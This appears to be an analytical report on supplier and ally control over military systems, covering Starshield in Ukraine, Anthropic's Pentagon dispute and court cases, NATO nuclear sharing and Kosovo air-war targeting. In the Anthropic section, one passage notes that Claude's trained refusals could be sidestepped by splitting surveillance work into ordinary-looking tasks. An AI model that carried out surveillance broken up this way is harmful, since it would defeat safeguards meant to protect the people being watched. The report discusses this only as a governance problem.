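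Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that decisions about Starlink access rested with the company. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

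CNN heard two opposite accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026). Some Trump officials said Musk had acted alone. A source said that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers that the White House gave the order. The evidence leans towards the second account, but it comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people, and nobody has published an order or the contract.

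Informal requests had been common for years, which helps explain the confusion. According to NDTV's *US Asked Musk For Years To Alter Starlink Service In Ukraine*, former officials told Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX several times to switch Starlink on or off abroad. The Biden administration wanted it off for Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon, and both administrations wanted it on inside Iran. When a government relies on informal requests, both it and the operator can later claim that the other made the decision.

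Ukraine reported new disruptions on 12 November. SpaceX called President Zelenskyy's account false, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). Later that month, Zelenskyy said the service was back to normal in territory Ukraine controlled but still restricted over occupied territory, so interceptors could not meet Russian drones early. When the BBC asked whether the White House had decided this, he answered, "Technically, it's SpaceX. Politically—I don't know", as quoted in UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*. Denys Senik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said the November restrictions had come without warning.

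Congress has more power over SpaceX than Ukraine does, but is slow to use it. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, wrote to Musk that using Starlink satellites in no way entitled SpaceX to change the Starshield service unilaterally. He added that he would find it difficult to keep supporting money for SpaceX's government systems until he received satisfactory answers (Himes, 2026). He could "ring-fence" the money, using the annual intelligence bill to withhold it until SpaceX meets set conditions (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). As of 21 November, more than five weeks after the first slowdown, Congress had withheld no money.

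Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is developing satellites, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu" Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. Britain also uses Starshield, with dedicated terminals and separate gateways to the network. The gateways may separate British traffic from other customers', but it still travels over SpaceX's satellites.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

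Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits in advance. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and they signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

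In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve them. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

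Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company notices designating it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the department began removing Claude from its own systems. The department did not apply the designation consistently, since parts of the NSA, which belongs to the department, were using Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

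### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

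On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It held that the statute applied to what a supplier does, regardless of motive. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised.

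Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority extended a law against hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor, and excused Hegseth for not giving the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

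Anthropic's warning is somewhat overstated, because the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute. A supplier whose limits the Pentagon had accepted would be in a stronger position. But if the ruling stands, a company that wants to keep a limit the Pentagon rejects risks losing business with both the Pentagon and other defence contractors. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

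### What rival suppliers accepted

Anthropic's rivals agreed to supply the Pentagon on broader terms. Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, Axios reported. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement also allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI responded to criticism within days by adding wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

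OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's but depend more on existing rules. OpenAI's published weapons clause bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not forbid autonomous weapons altogether. OpenAI says the contract ties use to the rules in force at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. The company also runs its models from its own cloud, controls their safeguards and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. These arrangements may matter more than the contract's wording because they give OpenAI a chance to notice a breach.

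### Who should decide how forces fight

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, but nobody elected Musk or Amodei. A commander also has to know before an operation whether the equipment will work, and cannot negotiate with a supplier once it has begun. If every supplier added its own limits, a force that used twenty companies' products could do only what all twenty allowed.

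The case for the companies is that a democratic government does not normally force firms to supply it. A firm may decline to make land mines, and the government can buy them from someone else. An "all lawful uses" term also lets the government interpret the law in secret, at least until someone with standing sues. And elected governments do not always take responsibility for their decisions, as the contradictory statements about Starshield show.

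A supplier has a stronger claim to know best about some limits than others. Anthropic has tested Claude more than any customer has, so the Pentagon should give a lot of weight to its warning that the model is too unreliable to choose targets. Anthropic has no comparable expertise about how much surveillance Americans should tolerate. Its refusal to help with surveillance is a matter of conscience, which entitles it to stay out but gives the government less reason to change its mind. Musk's Crimea decision rested on a prediction about Russian nuclear policy, on which SpaceX had no expertise.

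The timing of a company's refusal also matters. Anthropic stated its limit before signing, which left the Pentagon free to look elsewhere, and the Pentagon did so within hours. Ukraine says SpaceX revealed or changed its limit during an operation, which would have taken that choice away. The strongest argument against the designation is therefore that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's best reply is that contractors might have kept building Claude into military systems, where the same restrictions would reappear.

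### Limits written in a contract

If a limit is written down, everyone knows in advance what the operator will support, and a court has a text to interpret. A written limit can also protect a partner that has no vote. In the hypothetical case, suppose a company ran the network-attack system for state D under a contract that ruled out attacks on power grids. State C would have the limit it wanted without persuading D each time. But because C would not be a party to the contract, it usually could not sue to enforce the clause, and D and the company could delete the clause without asking C.

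The US government bought Starshield service for Ukraine from SpaceX, so Ukraine's army depends on terms that it did not sign and the public cannot read. A NATO member can announce and lift the caveats it places on the use of its own forces. But only the buyer and the seller can change a limit in their contract, and other members of a coalition may learn about it only when a system stops working.

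Courts are too slow to enforce such terms in a crisis. Anthropic waited more than five months for its August ruling, and the case in Washington was still open in November. Ukraine lost drones and missions after only a few days without fast-moving terminals. In practice, the party that controls access enforces the limit before anyone else can dispute it.

It is less clear which party operates Claude at the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court in March that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude in the military's classified systems and could not alter the model there during an operation. If so, its limits on military use depended on the refusals it had trained into the model and on the Pentagon keeping its word. Refusals are a weak protection against surveillance in particular, because the work can be split into ordinary-looking tasks, such as matching two lists of names. If Anthropic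 hosted the model, it could see more of how the model was used, but it could also interrupt operations, which the Pentagon feared.

A contract could reduce this problem by naming the officials who may order a restriction, requiring them to sign a dated order, and guaranteeing notice to the forces that rely on the service. The senators asked SpaceX to preserve its records on these points, including any notice requirements and who authorised each change. Even with such terms, the White House or Musk could still have slowed Starshield, but Ukraine would have known whom to call.

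## American nuclear weapons shared with NATO allies

Since 1950, allied governments have asked the United States to consult them before it uses nuclear weapons from their territory. They have obtained many promises, some in writing, but few physical means of enforcing them.

The American nuclear weapons now in Europe are B61 bombs, dropped from fighter aircraft. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) puts their number at about 100, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic states, report says* (Defense News, 2026) also lists Britain as a host. The stockpile peaked in 1970 at more than 7,000 weapons, including artillery shells, land mines and torpedoes, according to *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (Alberque, 2026).

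### From the vault to the aircraft

The bombs lie in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters, and American troops guard them. NATO describes American control and custody as "absolute". Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supply crews and dual-capable aircraft, which are fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. The crews practise every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, without live weapons.

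The wartime procedure is secret. Public statements and declassified papers suggest that a nuclear mission flown by an ally would go roughly like this:

1. A NATO commander, or a government under attack, asks for permission to use a weapon.
2. Allied governments discuss the request. A NATO factsheet from 2022, which Majnemer quotes, made "explicit political approval" by the Nuclear Planning Group a condition of any nuclear mission. Every NATO member except France belongs to this group.
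3. The US president decides. No general or defence secretary can give the order, as the chairman told a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017).
4. American custodians at the base receive the codes, unlock the bomb and release it to the allied crew.
5. The crew's own government orders it to take off.

Using the bombs physically requires the president's order and the codes, but not allied approval. A president who bypassed the Nuclear Planning Group could still have American troops unlock the bombs, and if American aircraft carried them, no allied government would need to order anyone to fly.

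### Missiles with two keys

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Europeans began to fear that an American president would hesitate to defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. That December, NATO agreed to base American intermediate-range missiles in Europe and to stock American warheads there for allied forces to use in wartime. The United States kept custody of the warheads, and only the president could authorise their launch, though he could delegate that power to NATO's supreme commander, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023).

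Britain took Thor missiles, while Italy and Turkey took Jupiters. The Thors were under *dual-key control* in the strict sense. A British officer turned one key to launch the missile, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead, so either could prevent a nuclear strike by not turning his key.

Italy wanted a say over every nuclear weapon on its soil. After some resistance, the United States agreed in 1962 that the two governments would decide on use together. But Majnemer points out that only the Jupiters had a physical second key, and they left Italy in 1963. For all the other American weapons in Italy, the Italian government had to rely on the written agreement.

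Today's bombs are sometimes also called dual-key weapons. Mattelaer uses the term in *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a 'Nuclear Alliance'* (2021) because an ally's aircraft can deliver a bomb only if both the ally and the United States consent. But the ally's "key" is its authority over its own pilots, and the bomb itself can work without it. A British officer could disable the missile by withholding his key, whereas if the Belgian government grounded its fighters, American aircraft could still collect the bombs intact.

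Britain considered asking for physical keys again in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history based on declassified papers, the government decided against it because a second key would have implied that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and because Italy, which was to host the same missiles, would have wanted one too. The government did have an informal check, since the launchers were supposed to leave their bases before firing and needed help from the national authorities to do so. This check was incomplete because the missiles could technically be fired from inside the bases.

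### Permissive action links

American nuclear bombs and artillery shells spread through Europe without a second key, and for some years little physically prevented their unauthorized use. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos weapons physicist. Agnew later described allied fighter-bombers standing ready with American nuclear bombs under their wings, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The United States formally had custody, but a determined allied unit could have taken off with a working bomb.

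Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, developed the *permissive action link*, a release lock built into a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered its installation on nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Early versions were electromechanical combination locks that interrupted the arming circuit, blocking the signals needed for a nuclear explosion until someone entered the right number. Later versions use longer, encrypted codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

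The locks work against anyone who has the bomb but not the code, such as a thief, an allied pilot acting alone, a host government that seizes the base, or an American crew without orders. They do not restrain the president, and because the United States holds the whole code, a host can't use them to refuse its consent. An engineer could have split the code so that the bomb needed one part from Washington and another from Rome, which would have given Italy the electronic equivalent of its Jupiter key. But the United States wanted to guard against its allies using the bombs and did not want them to have a check on its own use.

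The locks made the weapons easier to share because the United States could keep bombs on an ally's base, close to the ally's aircraft, without giving the ally a usable weapon. Mattelaer writes that allies could become nuclear powers "at the turning of a US key" in a crisis. Until then, they have trained crews and modified aircraft but no nuclear weapon they can use. He also argues that nuclear sharing was acceptable under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, as long as the United States kept full custody in peacetime.

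### Promises to consult

On 30 November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that the United States had always been considering using the atomic bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington the following week. Truman assured him privately that he would talk to London before using the bomb, unless the United States itself was attacked. Attlee asked for this in writing. According to papers published by the National Security Archive (2005), Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word made it no better. His successor, Eisenhower, declined to renew the promise.

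Britain gained more say over weapons that would fly from its own bases. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". That wording gave Washington an escape clause. The Murphy–Dean agreement of 1958 added a procedure for when a Soviet attack seemed imminent. Commanders could send their bombers towards the Soviet Union before the president and the prime minister had finished conferring, but the crews could not pass a set line without a further order. This gave the leaders time to consult without leaving the bombers exposed on the ground.

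The United States insisted on keeping these understandings secret, partly so that other allies would not ask for the same. In 1965 it agreed to consult Britain about nuclear depth charges that it stored in Britain for a Dutch anti-submarine unit. The Dutch, whose crews would have dropped them, did not know about the basic Anglo-American understanding.

Canada negotiated openly for a say in how the weapons were used. Lester Pearson, as opposition leader in 1963, told Canadians that the Americans would hold the trigger while Canada controlled the safety catch. As prime minister, he obtained an agreement that both governments had to authorise use. The Canadian military had objected because the weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers and there might be no time to get approval. To address this, a further agreement in 1965 let the commander of North American air defence bypass Ottawa in certain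 emergencies, which included a Soviet attack on another NATO member and covered most of the situations in which the weapons were likely to be fired.

Allies without their own agreements had only what NATO could offer. In May 1962, at a meeting in Athens, NATO governments adopted guidelines that depended on the kind of attack:

| Soviet action | Consultation under the Athens guidelines |
| --- | --- |
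| Nuclear attack on NATO | Possibilities "extremely limited" |
| Large-scale conventional attack | "Anticipated" |
| Smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold | Required in the North Atlantic Council before use |

The promise to consult was therefore firmest in cases where there was little pressure to use nuclear weapons, so Washington could keep it most easily. The guidelines called for consultation "time and circumstances permitting". A US Senate report concluded in 1985 that this wording meant consultation was not mandatory, and that the American chain of command did not require it either.

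The Athens meeting left open who would make the decision and how. Two months later, a Pentagon paper noted that nobody had officially defined how the council would reach a decision. When asked in 1966 what he did with requests for nuclear release during an exercise, the supreme commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, said he put them on the secretary general's desk and the secretary general took them from there.

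### The Multilateral Force

While diplomats argued over consultation, the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO members would own, pay for and sail together. The Eisenhower administration raised the idea in 1960, and the Kennedy administration developed it. Of all the plans for sharing nuclear weapons, it came closest to joint ownership.

By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles, for a total of 200. The ships would resemble merchant vessels and hide among ordinary traffic. Each would have a crew from at least three countries, so that no government could order a ship home and acquire a nuclear force. The estimated cost was about $5 billion over ten years. The United States and West Germany would have paid most of it, with shares of up to 40% each under discussion, and Italy, Britain and smaller members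 would have paid the rest.

Sceptics doubted that a mixed crew could run a warship, so the US Navy tried it. From mid-1964 until the end of 1965, sailors from the United States, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Greece, Turkey and the Netherlands served together on an American destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*. The Navy considered the trial a success. It showed that the sailors could eat the same food, follow the same discipline and work in a common language. But the destroyer carried no Polaris missiles, and the trial did not test how the seven governments would agree to fire one.

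The project failed on that question. Under the American proposals, the fleet could fire only with Washington's consent. Europeans who doubted that a president would risk Chicago for Hamburg would have been paying for a fleet that still depended on his decision. To make the offer more attractive, American officials suggested that the veto might lapse one day. In November 1963 Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, said in Brussels that the United States did not rule out European control of the force as Europe moved towards unity. Europe was nowhere near a political union that could take such control, so the concession committed Washington to little. It still alarmed those who feared that West Germany would end up with a share in a nuclear force that Washington could not stop.

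Voting schemes did not solve the problem. In 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, suggested weighted voting or a smaller deciding group, but Washington accepted neither. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five members should decide by majority in wartime. Michaels notes that three countries without nuclear weapons could then outvote the United States and Britain, the only two nuclear powers in the scheme, on the use of a nuclear force.

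The plan met opposition inside and outside NATO. France wanted its own weapons. In late 1964, Britain's new Labour government proposed an alternative built around British submarines and bombers, with a permanent American veto. The Soviet Union said it would not sign a non-proliferation treaty that left room for German participation in the plan. Congress was unenthusiastic, and in December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join. Discussion continued for a while, but by the mid-1960s NATO had given up on sharing hardware and turned to improving consultation.

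West Germany would have paid up to two fifths of the cost of the Multilateral Force without gaining the power to fire it. It could have gained a right to stop the fleet from firing, but the United States had thousands of other weapons that it could use alone. However shares and crews were divided, the United States had to choose whether to keep its own veto. If it did, joint ownership would have added little to what allies already had. Giving up the veto would have given other governments the power to start a nuclear war on its behalf.

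### The Nuclear Planning Group

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, which gave members without nuclear weapons a regular place to discuss targets, doctrine and deployments with the Americans. During the Cold War the group had no real part in wartime decisions, which belonged to other NATO bodies and ultimately to the nuclear powers. It had influence before any war, through guidelines and plans that shaped which options a president would have.

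In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries where a weapon would be used or from which it would be launched, the country that supplied or manned the aircraft or missile, and the country that supplied the warhead, which was the United States. The allies did not define how much weight these views would carry.

The same year, the secretary general sent members a questionnaire about how consultation would work, including who would take the final decision. Every ally replied except the United States. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, later explained that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. American officials also rejected a Canadian and British suggestion that the council should be able to veto a weapon's use after the president had released it. They argued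 that an enemy could then block NATO's response by destroying a headquarters or cutting its communications. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

Exercises exposed other weaknesses. In 1968 staff officers practised writing requests that made the military situation sound desperate enough for political leaders to approve them. In 1975 messages took so long to reach capitals that American officials worried leaders would have little time to deliberate. Senior politicians mostly stayed away and let officials play their parts. NATO therefore practised carrying out a nuclear order more thoroughly than getting governments to agree on one.

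In June 2025 NATO's policy page called the group a forum for "consultation" on nuclear deterrence. The May 2026 version calls it the senior body for "consultation and decision-making" and adds that its role covers crisis and conflict as well as peacetime. Neither version repeats the 2022 statement that a nuclear mission requires the group's explicit approval. NATO has announced no change to the president's authority or to the custody of the bombs, although the new wording suggests a larger role for the allies. The 2026 page also states that allies keep "political control" of all aspects of nuclear deterrence. This is consistent with absolute American control of the bombs only if "political control" means agreeing on policy in advance.

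### Credibility against consensus

Majnemer argues that this vagueness hides a conflict that NATO cannot remove. A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that someone will carry it out, and every additional government with a veto gives the enemy a reason to doubt that. But a host without a veto has to accept that the United States may start a nuclear exchange from the host's territory, with the host's aircraft and pilots, in a cause the host opposes. An enemy might retaliate against the host even if the host had not agreed.

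Suppose that Russia, losing a war in the Baltic region, used one small nuclear weapon against a NATO airfield. Under the 2022 statement, all 31 members of the Nuclear Planning Group would have to approve a nuclear reply. Estonia might want one at once, while Germany might prefer a heavy conventional attack and Turkey might want talks. Russia would have less to fear from using the weapon if it expected them to disagree. Letting the president ignore the disagreement would give Russia more to fear, but it would also give Germany more to fear.

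West Germany spent years asking for a say over weapons that would explode on German soil, but it also wanted a quick decision, because a late one would mean more fighting, and possibly more nuclear explosions, deep inside Germany. Its officials recognised that letting several countries veto nuclear use would weaken deterrence, which gave them a reason to leave the decision to Washington. In the 1950s, some Danish officials feared that if the public learned that Denmark had influence over nuclear use, it would demand that the government use this influence to say no.

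More credible promises of nuclear protection do not always reassure the protected country. Majnemer cites research by Lauren Sukin in South Korea, where people with more faith in America's nuclear commitment could be more supportive of a South Korean bomb. Sukin attributes this to the risk that a protector willing to use nuclear weapons might do so when the protected country does not want it to.

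Mattelaer sees less conflict because he thinks allied participation makes the threat more credible. An enemy then faces many countries that have trained together and accepted part of the risk. He is probably right about peacetime, when joint exercises are a visible sign of commitment. The two views are compatible if allies add credibility by taking part but reduce it when they gain a veto. For example, training German pilots for a nuclear mission may impress Moscow, but giving Germany the right to cancel the mission on the day could have the opposite effect.

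The conflict is also less severe because the B61s are a small part of the American arsenal. The United States could answer a Russian strike with missiles from submarines or from its own territory, and no host could stop them. An allied veto over the bombs would therefore weaken one option, a limited strike from Europe, without removing the American nuclear threat. The veto would also protect the allies less than it seems to, because a host could keep its own airfield out of the opening of a nuclear war but could not prevent the war.

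During the Cold War, NATO mostly lived with the contradiction by leaving the rules unclear. Majnemer observes that deterrence and the alliance held. That is weak evidence that vagueness works, since the Soviet Union never attacked and nobody had to apply the rules. Vagueness also requires allies to trust that the United States will respect their basic interests, honour its agreements and look after the weapons competently. Majnemer thinks the Trump administration has given them reason to doubt all three, citing its threats against Canada and Greenland, its readiness to abandon commitments, and the dismissal and hurried rehiring of staff at the agency that oversees the stockpile.

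### What an ally can withhold

An ally can refuse to supply things the United States would want for a nuclear mission, whatever its agreements say. How much a refusal matters depends on who would fly the bombs. The estimates for individual bases in this table are the 2023 figures Majnemer uses, and the information on Britain comes from Alberque.

| Host | Aircraft that would carry the bombs | How the United States could get round a refusal |
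| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium, Germany, Netherlands | The host's | Keep the bombs from the host's crews and use American aircraft |
| Italy, Ghedi (10–15 bombs) | Italian | The same, perhaps from Aviano |
| Italy, Aviano (20–30 bombs) | American, based there | Fly anyway unless Italy obstructs the base |
| Turkey, Incirlik (20–30 bombs) | American, flown in during a crisis | Needs access to the base and Turkish airspace |
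| Britain, Lakenheath | American, based there | Fly anyway unless Britain obstructs the base |

Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands can ground their own aircraft with a single order. This gives them a veto over their own participation, similar to a caveat on the use of their troops. It stops the mission only if the United States has no time to bring in replacements, which might be the case in a fast-moving crisis.

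Turkey's air force has no part in the mission, but in one respect Turkey has more power than hosts whose air forces do. It doesn't let the United States station combat aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so American pilots would have to fly in before they could use the bombs stored there. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities closed the airspace around the base for a time and cut its mains electricity for almost a week, so the Americans ran it on generators. These measures weren't aimed at the bombs, but they showed how easily a host can obstruct a foreign force that depends on its roads, power and permission to fly.

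Refusing the use of bases or airspace constrains the operator less when it has another route or another willing host. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory on the way from Britain to Libya. Britain had agreed to let the bombers take off from its territory, and they flew a much longer route over the Atlantic to carry out the attack.

Members without bombs can withhold even less. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary and Poland are among those that have agreed to support nuclear missions with conventional aircraft, which refuel the bombers, scout ahead or attack air defences. If Washington acted without NATO's approval, it might lose this help. Majnemer doubts that this would stop Washington, because American forces could do the same jobs and some of the allies might help anyway.

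Allies can also withhold political support. A president who used nuclear weapons from Europe against the Europeans' wishes would destroy the alliance the weapons were meant to defend. Eisenhower recognised this when he wrote that the United States could not wholly disregard British views if it wanted Britain to fight as an ally. This is probably the allies' strongest restraint, and it does not depend on controlling keys or runways. It would be weaker after an attack like Pearl Harbor, when, as Eisenhower said, the United States would have to act at once. It would also be weaker against a president who no longer valued the alliance and so had less to lose by ignoring it.

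An ally can leave the arrangement. American nuclear weapons left Canada in 1984 and Greece in 2001, and neither country kept any weapons or codes. An ally that leaves no longer bears the risk of hosting, but it also loses any special influence that hosting gave it, and the bombs in neighbouring countries remain.

### Who decides after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Several European governments have recently moved to expand their nuclear role. Britain announced at the NATO summit of June 2025 that it would rejoin the air mission, and it is buying 12 F-35A fighters to do so. It already has nuclear missiles on its own submarines, but the new aircraft would carry American bombs and need American permission to use them. The campaign group Salisbury CND calls the purchase more a diplomatic gesture than a military necessity. Even so, London could refuse to let British pilots fly their part of the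 mission, a power it does not have over Americans flying from Lakenheath.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that American officials were open to placing nuclear weapons in more European countries as the United States reduced its conventional forces on the continent. Poland and the Baltic states were interested. Washington would keep sole authority over their use, according to the summary in Ta Nea's *Ευρώπη σε νέα εποχή αποτροπής* (2026). PBS's *Poland and Lithuania explore playing bigger role in NATO's nuclear deterrence* reported that Polish and Lithuanian ministers had confirmed that talks were under way. Other anonymous officials denied that anyone was discussing new deployments of American weapons and described the preparations as a precaution in case NATO suddenly had to move weapons in a crisis, according to Investor.bg's *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява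 планирането*.

Finland's parliament voted 125 to 61 that month to lift the country's long-standing ban on nuclear weapons, allowing them to enter or cross its territory in allied defence operations. The Nuclear Planning Group met on 18 June and issued its first public statement since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*. The ministers promised modern weapons and better planning, but the statement did not include how they would decide whether to use the weapons. Kubik (2026) reported in *Bitwa o broń jądrową dla Polski* that it was still uncertain by late August whether Poland would join the sharing arrangement.

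Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, thinks permanent storage in new countries is unlikely for now. A new host would need a defence agreement on atomic energy that goes before Congress and a second agreement on custody and costs. It would be easier to certify more allied F-35As to carry the bombs, including those of countries that host none. The current participants and Britain together have ordered or plan to buy about 213 F-35As. Adding the eight other allies on his list would bring the total to roughly 570 to 600. He also favours spreading aircraft among many more airfields in a crisis, because Russia could now destroy all the bombs and the aircraft meant to carry them by striking seven bases.

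These changes would reduce each existing host's power without taking away any of its formal rights. Every participant, new or existing, could keep its own pilots at home, but a single refusal would have less effect as more governments joined. If only four allied air forces can fly the mission, one refusal may matter a great deal, but if twelve can, Washington can turn to the allies most willing to agree, which are likely to include those nearest Russia.

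France offers Europeans a second nuclear protector. Poland has joined a French scheme to explore temporarily deploying parts of France's nuclear force in allied countries. This could make European states less dependent on the American president. But French presidents have always insisted that they alone decide when to use French weapons. West Germany spent more than a decade asking to be consulted about French missiles that would probably have landed on its own territory. France pledged in 1986 to consult it, but the two governments had still not worked out how to do so by the end of the Cold War.

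## NATO's air war over Kosovo and its jointly owned radar aircraft

NATO has never had to use its rules for nuclear consultation, but in 1999 its governments spent 78 days arguing over the limits of a bombing campaign as they carried it out. From 24 March to 9 June the alliance bombed Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, stop his forces from killing and expelling the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. General Wesley Clark, an American, ran the operation as NATO's supreme commander in Europe and answered to all 19 member governments. He also commanded US forces in Europe, a job in which he answered only to the US government.

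### Three phases

NATO divided the air war into phases so that governments could agree to limited force before they had to decide on more. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) describes how the North Atlantic Council dealt with each phase.

| Phase | Main targets | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Air defences and some command posts | On 30 January the council let NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, begin once diplomacy had failed |
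| II | More fixed military targets in Serbia, and Yugoslav forces in Kosovo | The council agreed on 27 March |
| III | Military leadership, command centres, fuel and weapons depots, including in and around Belgrade | The council never formally agreed, but gave de facto approval on 30 March |

The informality of Phase III was probably deliberate, and it served the same purpose as NATO's silence procedure.

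Most of the governments expected to need only the first phase. According to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the allies had approved only about 50 targets beforehand, mostly air defences and none in downtown Belgrade, and expected to hit them within two days. Milosevic responded to the bombing by speeding up the expulsions.

Before Phase II of the air war, NATO ambassadors argued for more than eight hours. Klaus Naumann, the German general who chaired NATO's military committee, said it was time to hit both the head and the tail of the snake. This infuriated the Greek and Italian representatives, who wanted to pause the bombing over Easter in the hope of negotiations. NATO did not pause, and its consensus rule may have worked against Greece and Italy, because the council had already authorised the bombing and they needed the other members' agreement to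 interrupt it.

### Who could refuse a target

A proposed target went through several stages of review. Analysts in England collected the intelligence on it. Planners in Belgium and Germany then estimated its military value and the likely harm to civilians, and lawyers checked it against the laws of war. A targeting board reviewed it next, followed by an American admiral in Naples and then Clark. GAO cites a count of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, of which 495 also needed approval from higher up. That step often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended.

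Every member had a veto in the council, but few used it on individual targets. Lambeth writes that only the United States, Britain and France ever reviewed individual targets. All three insisted on seeing any that were politically important or close to civilians, and France also wanted to see targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics. The other 16 governments voted only on new categories of target.

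Lambeth also reports that the Dutch government refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's presidential palace because it contained a Rembrandt. This is hard to reconcile with a rule under which the Dutch did not review targets. Perhaps they objected informally, and the other allies didn't think the palace was worth arguing over.

A government could refuse to take part in an attack without blocking it. Lambeth describes targets that some allies would not let anyone attack from their soil, and others that they would not hit themselves but were content for someone else to hit. A refusal to hit a target is a caveat, and it hinders the operation little if another air force is available. Refusing the use of a base can hinder it more. Allied aircraft flew from 13 bases in Italy, so NATO had good reason to listen to the Italian government even though Italy was not one of the three reviewers.

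### Belgrade, the bridges and the power supply

The allies' limits delayed several of the strikes Clark wanted. On the sixth day he asked to attack the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade. NATO's political leaders refused, calling the strikes "premature", but cruise missiles had hit two interior ministry buildings by the end of the third week. That week, governments also refused to let him attack the state television network, and NATO began attacking television stations in Belgrade on 21 April. Clark waited more than a month for permission to bomb one of Milosevic's villas.

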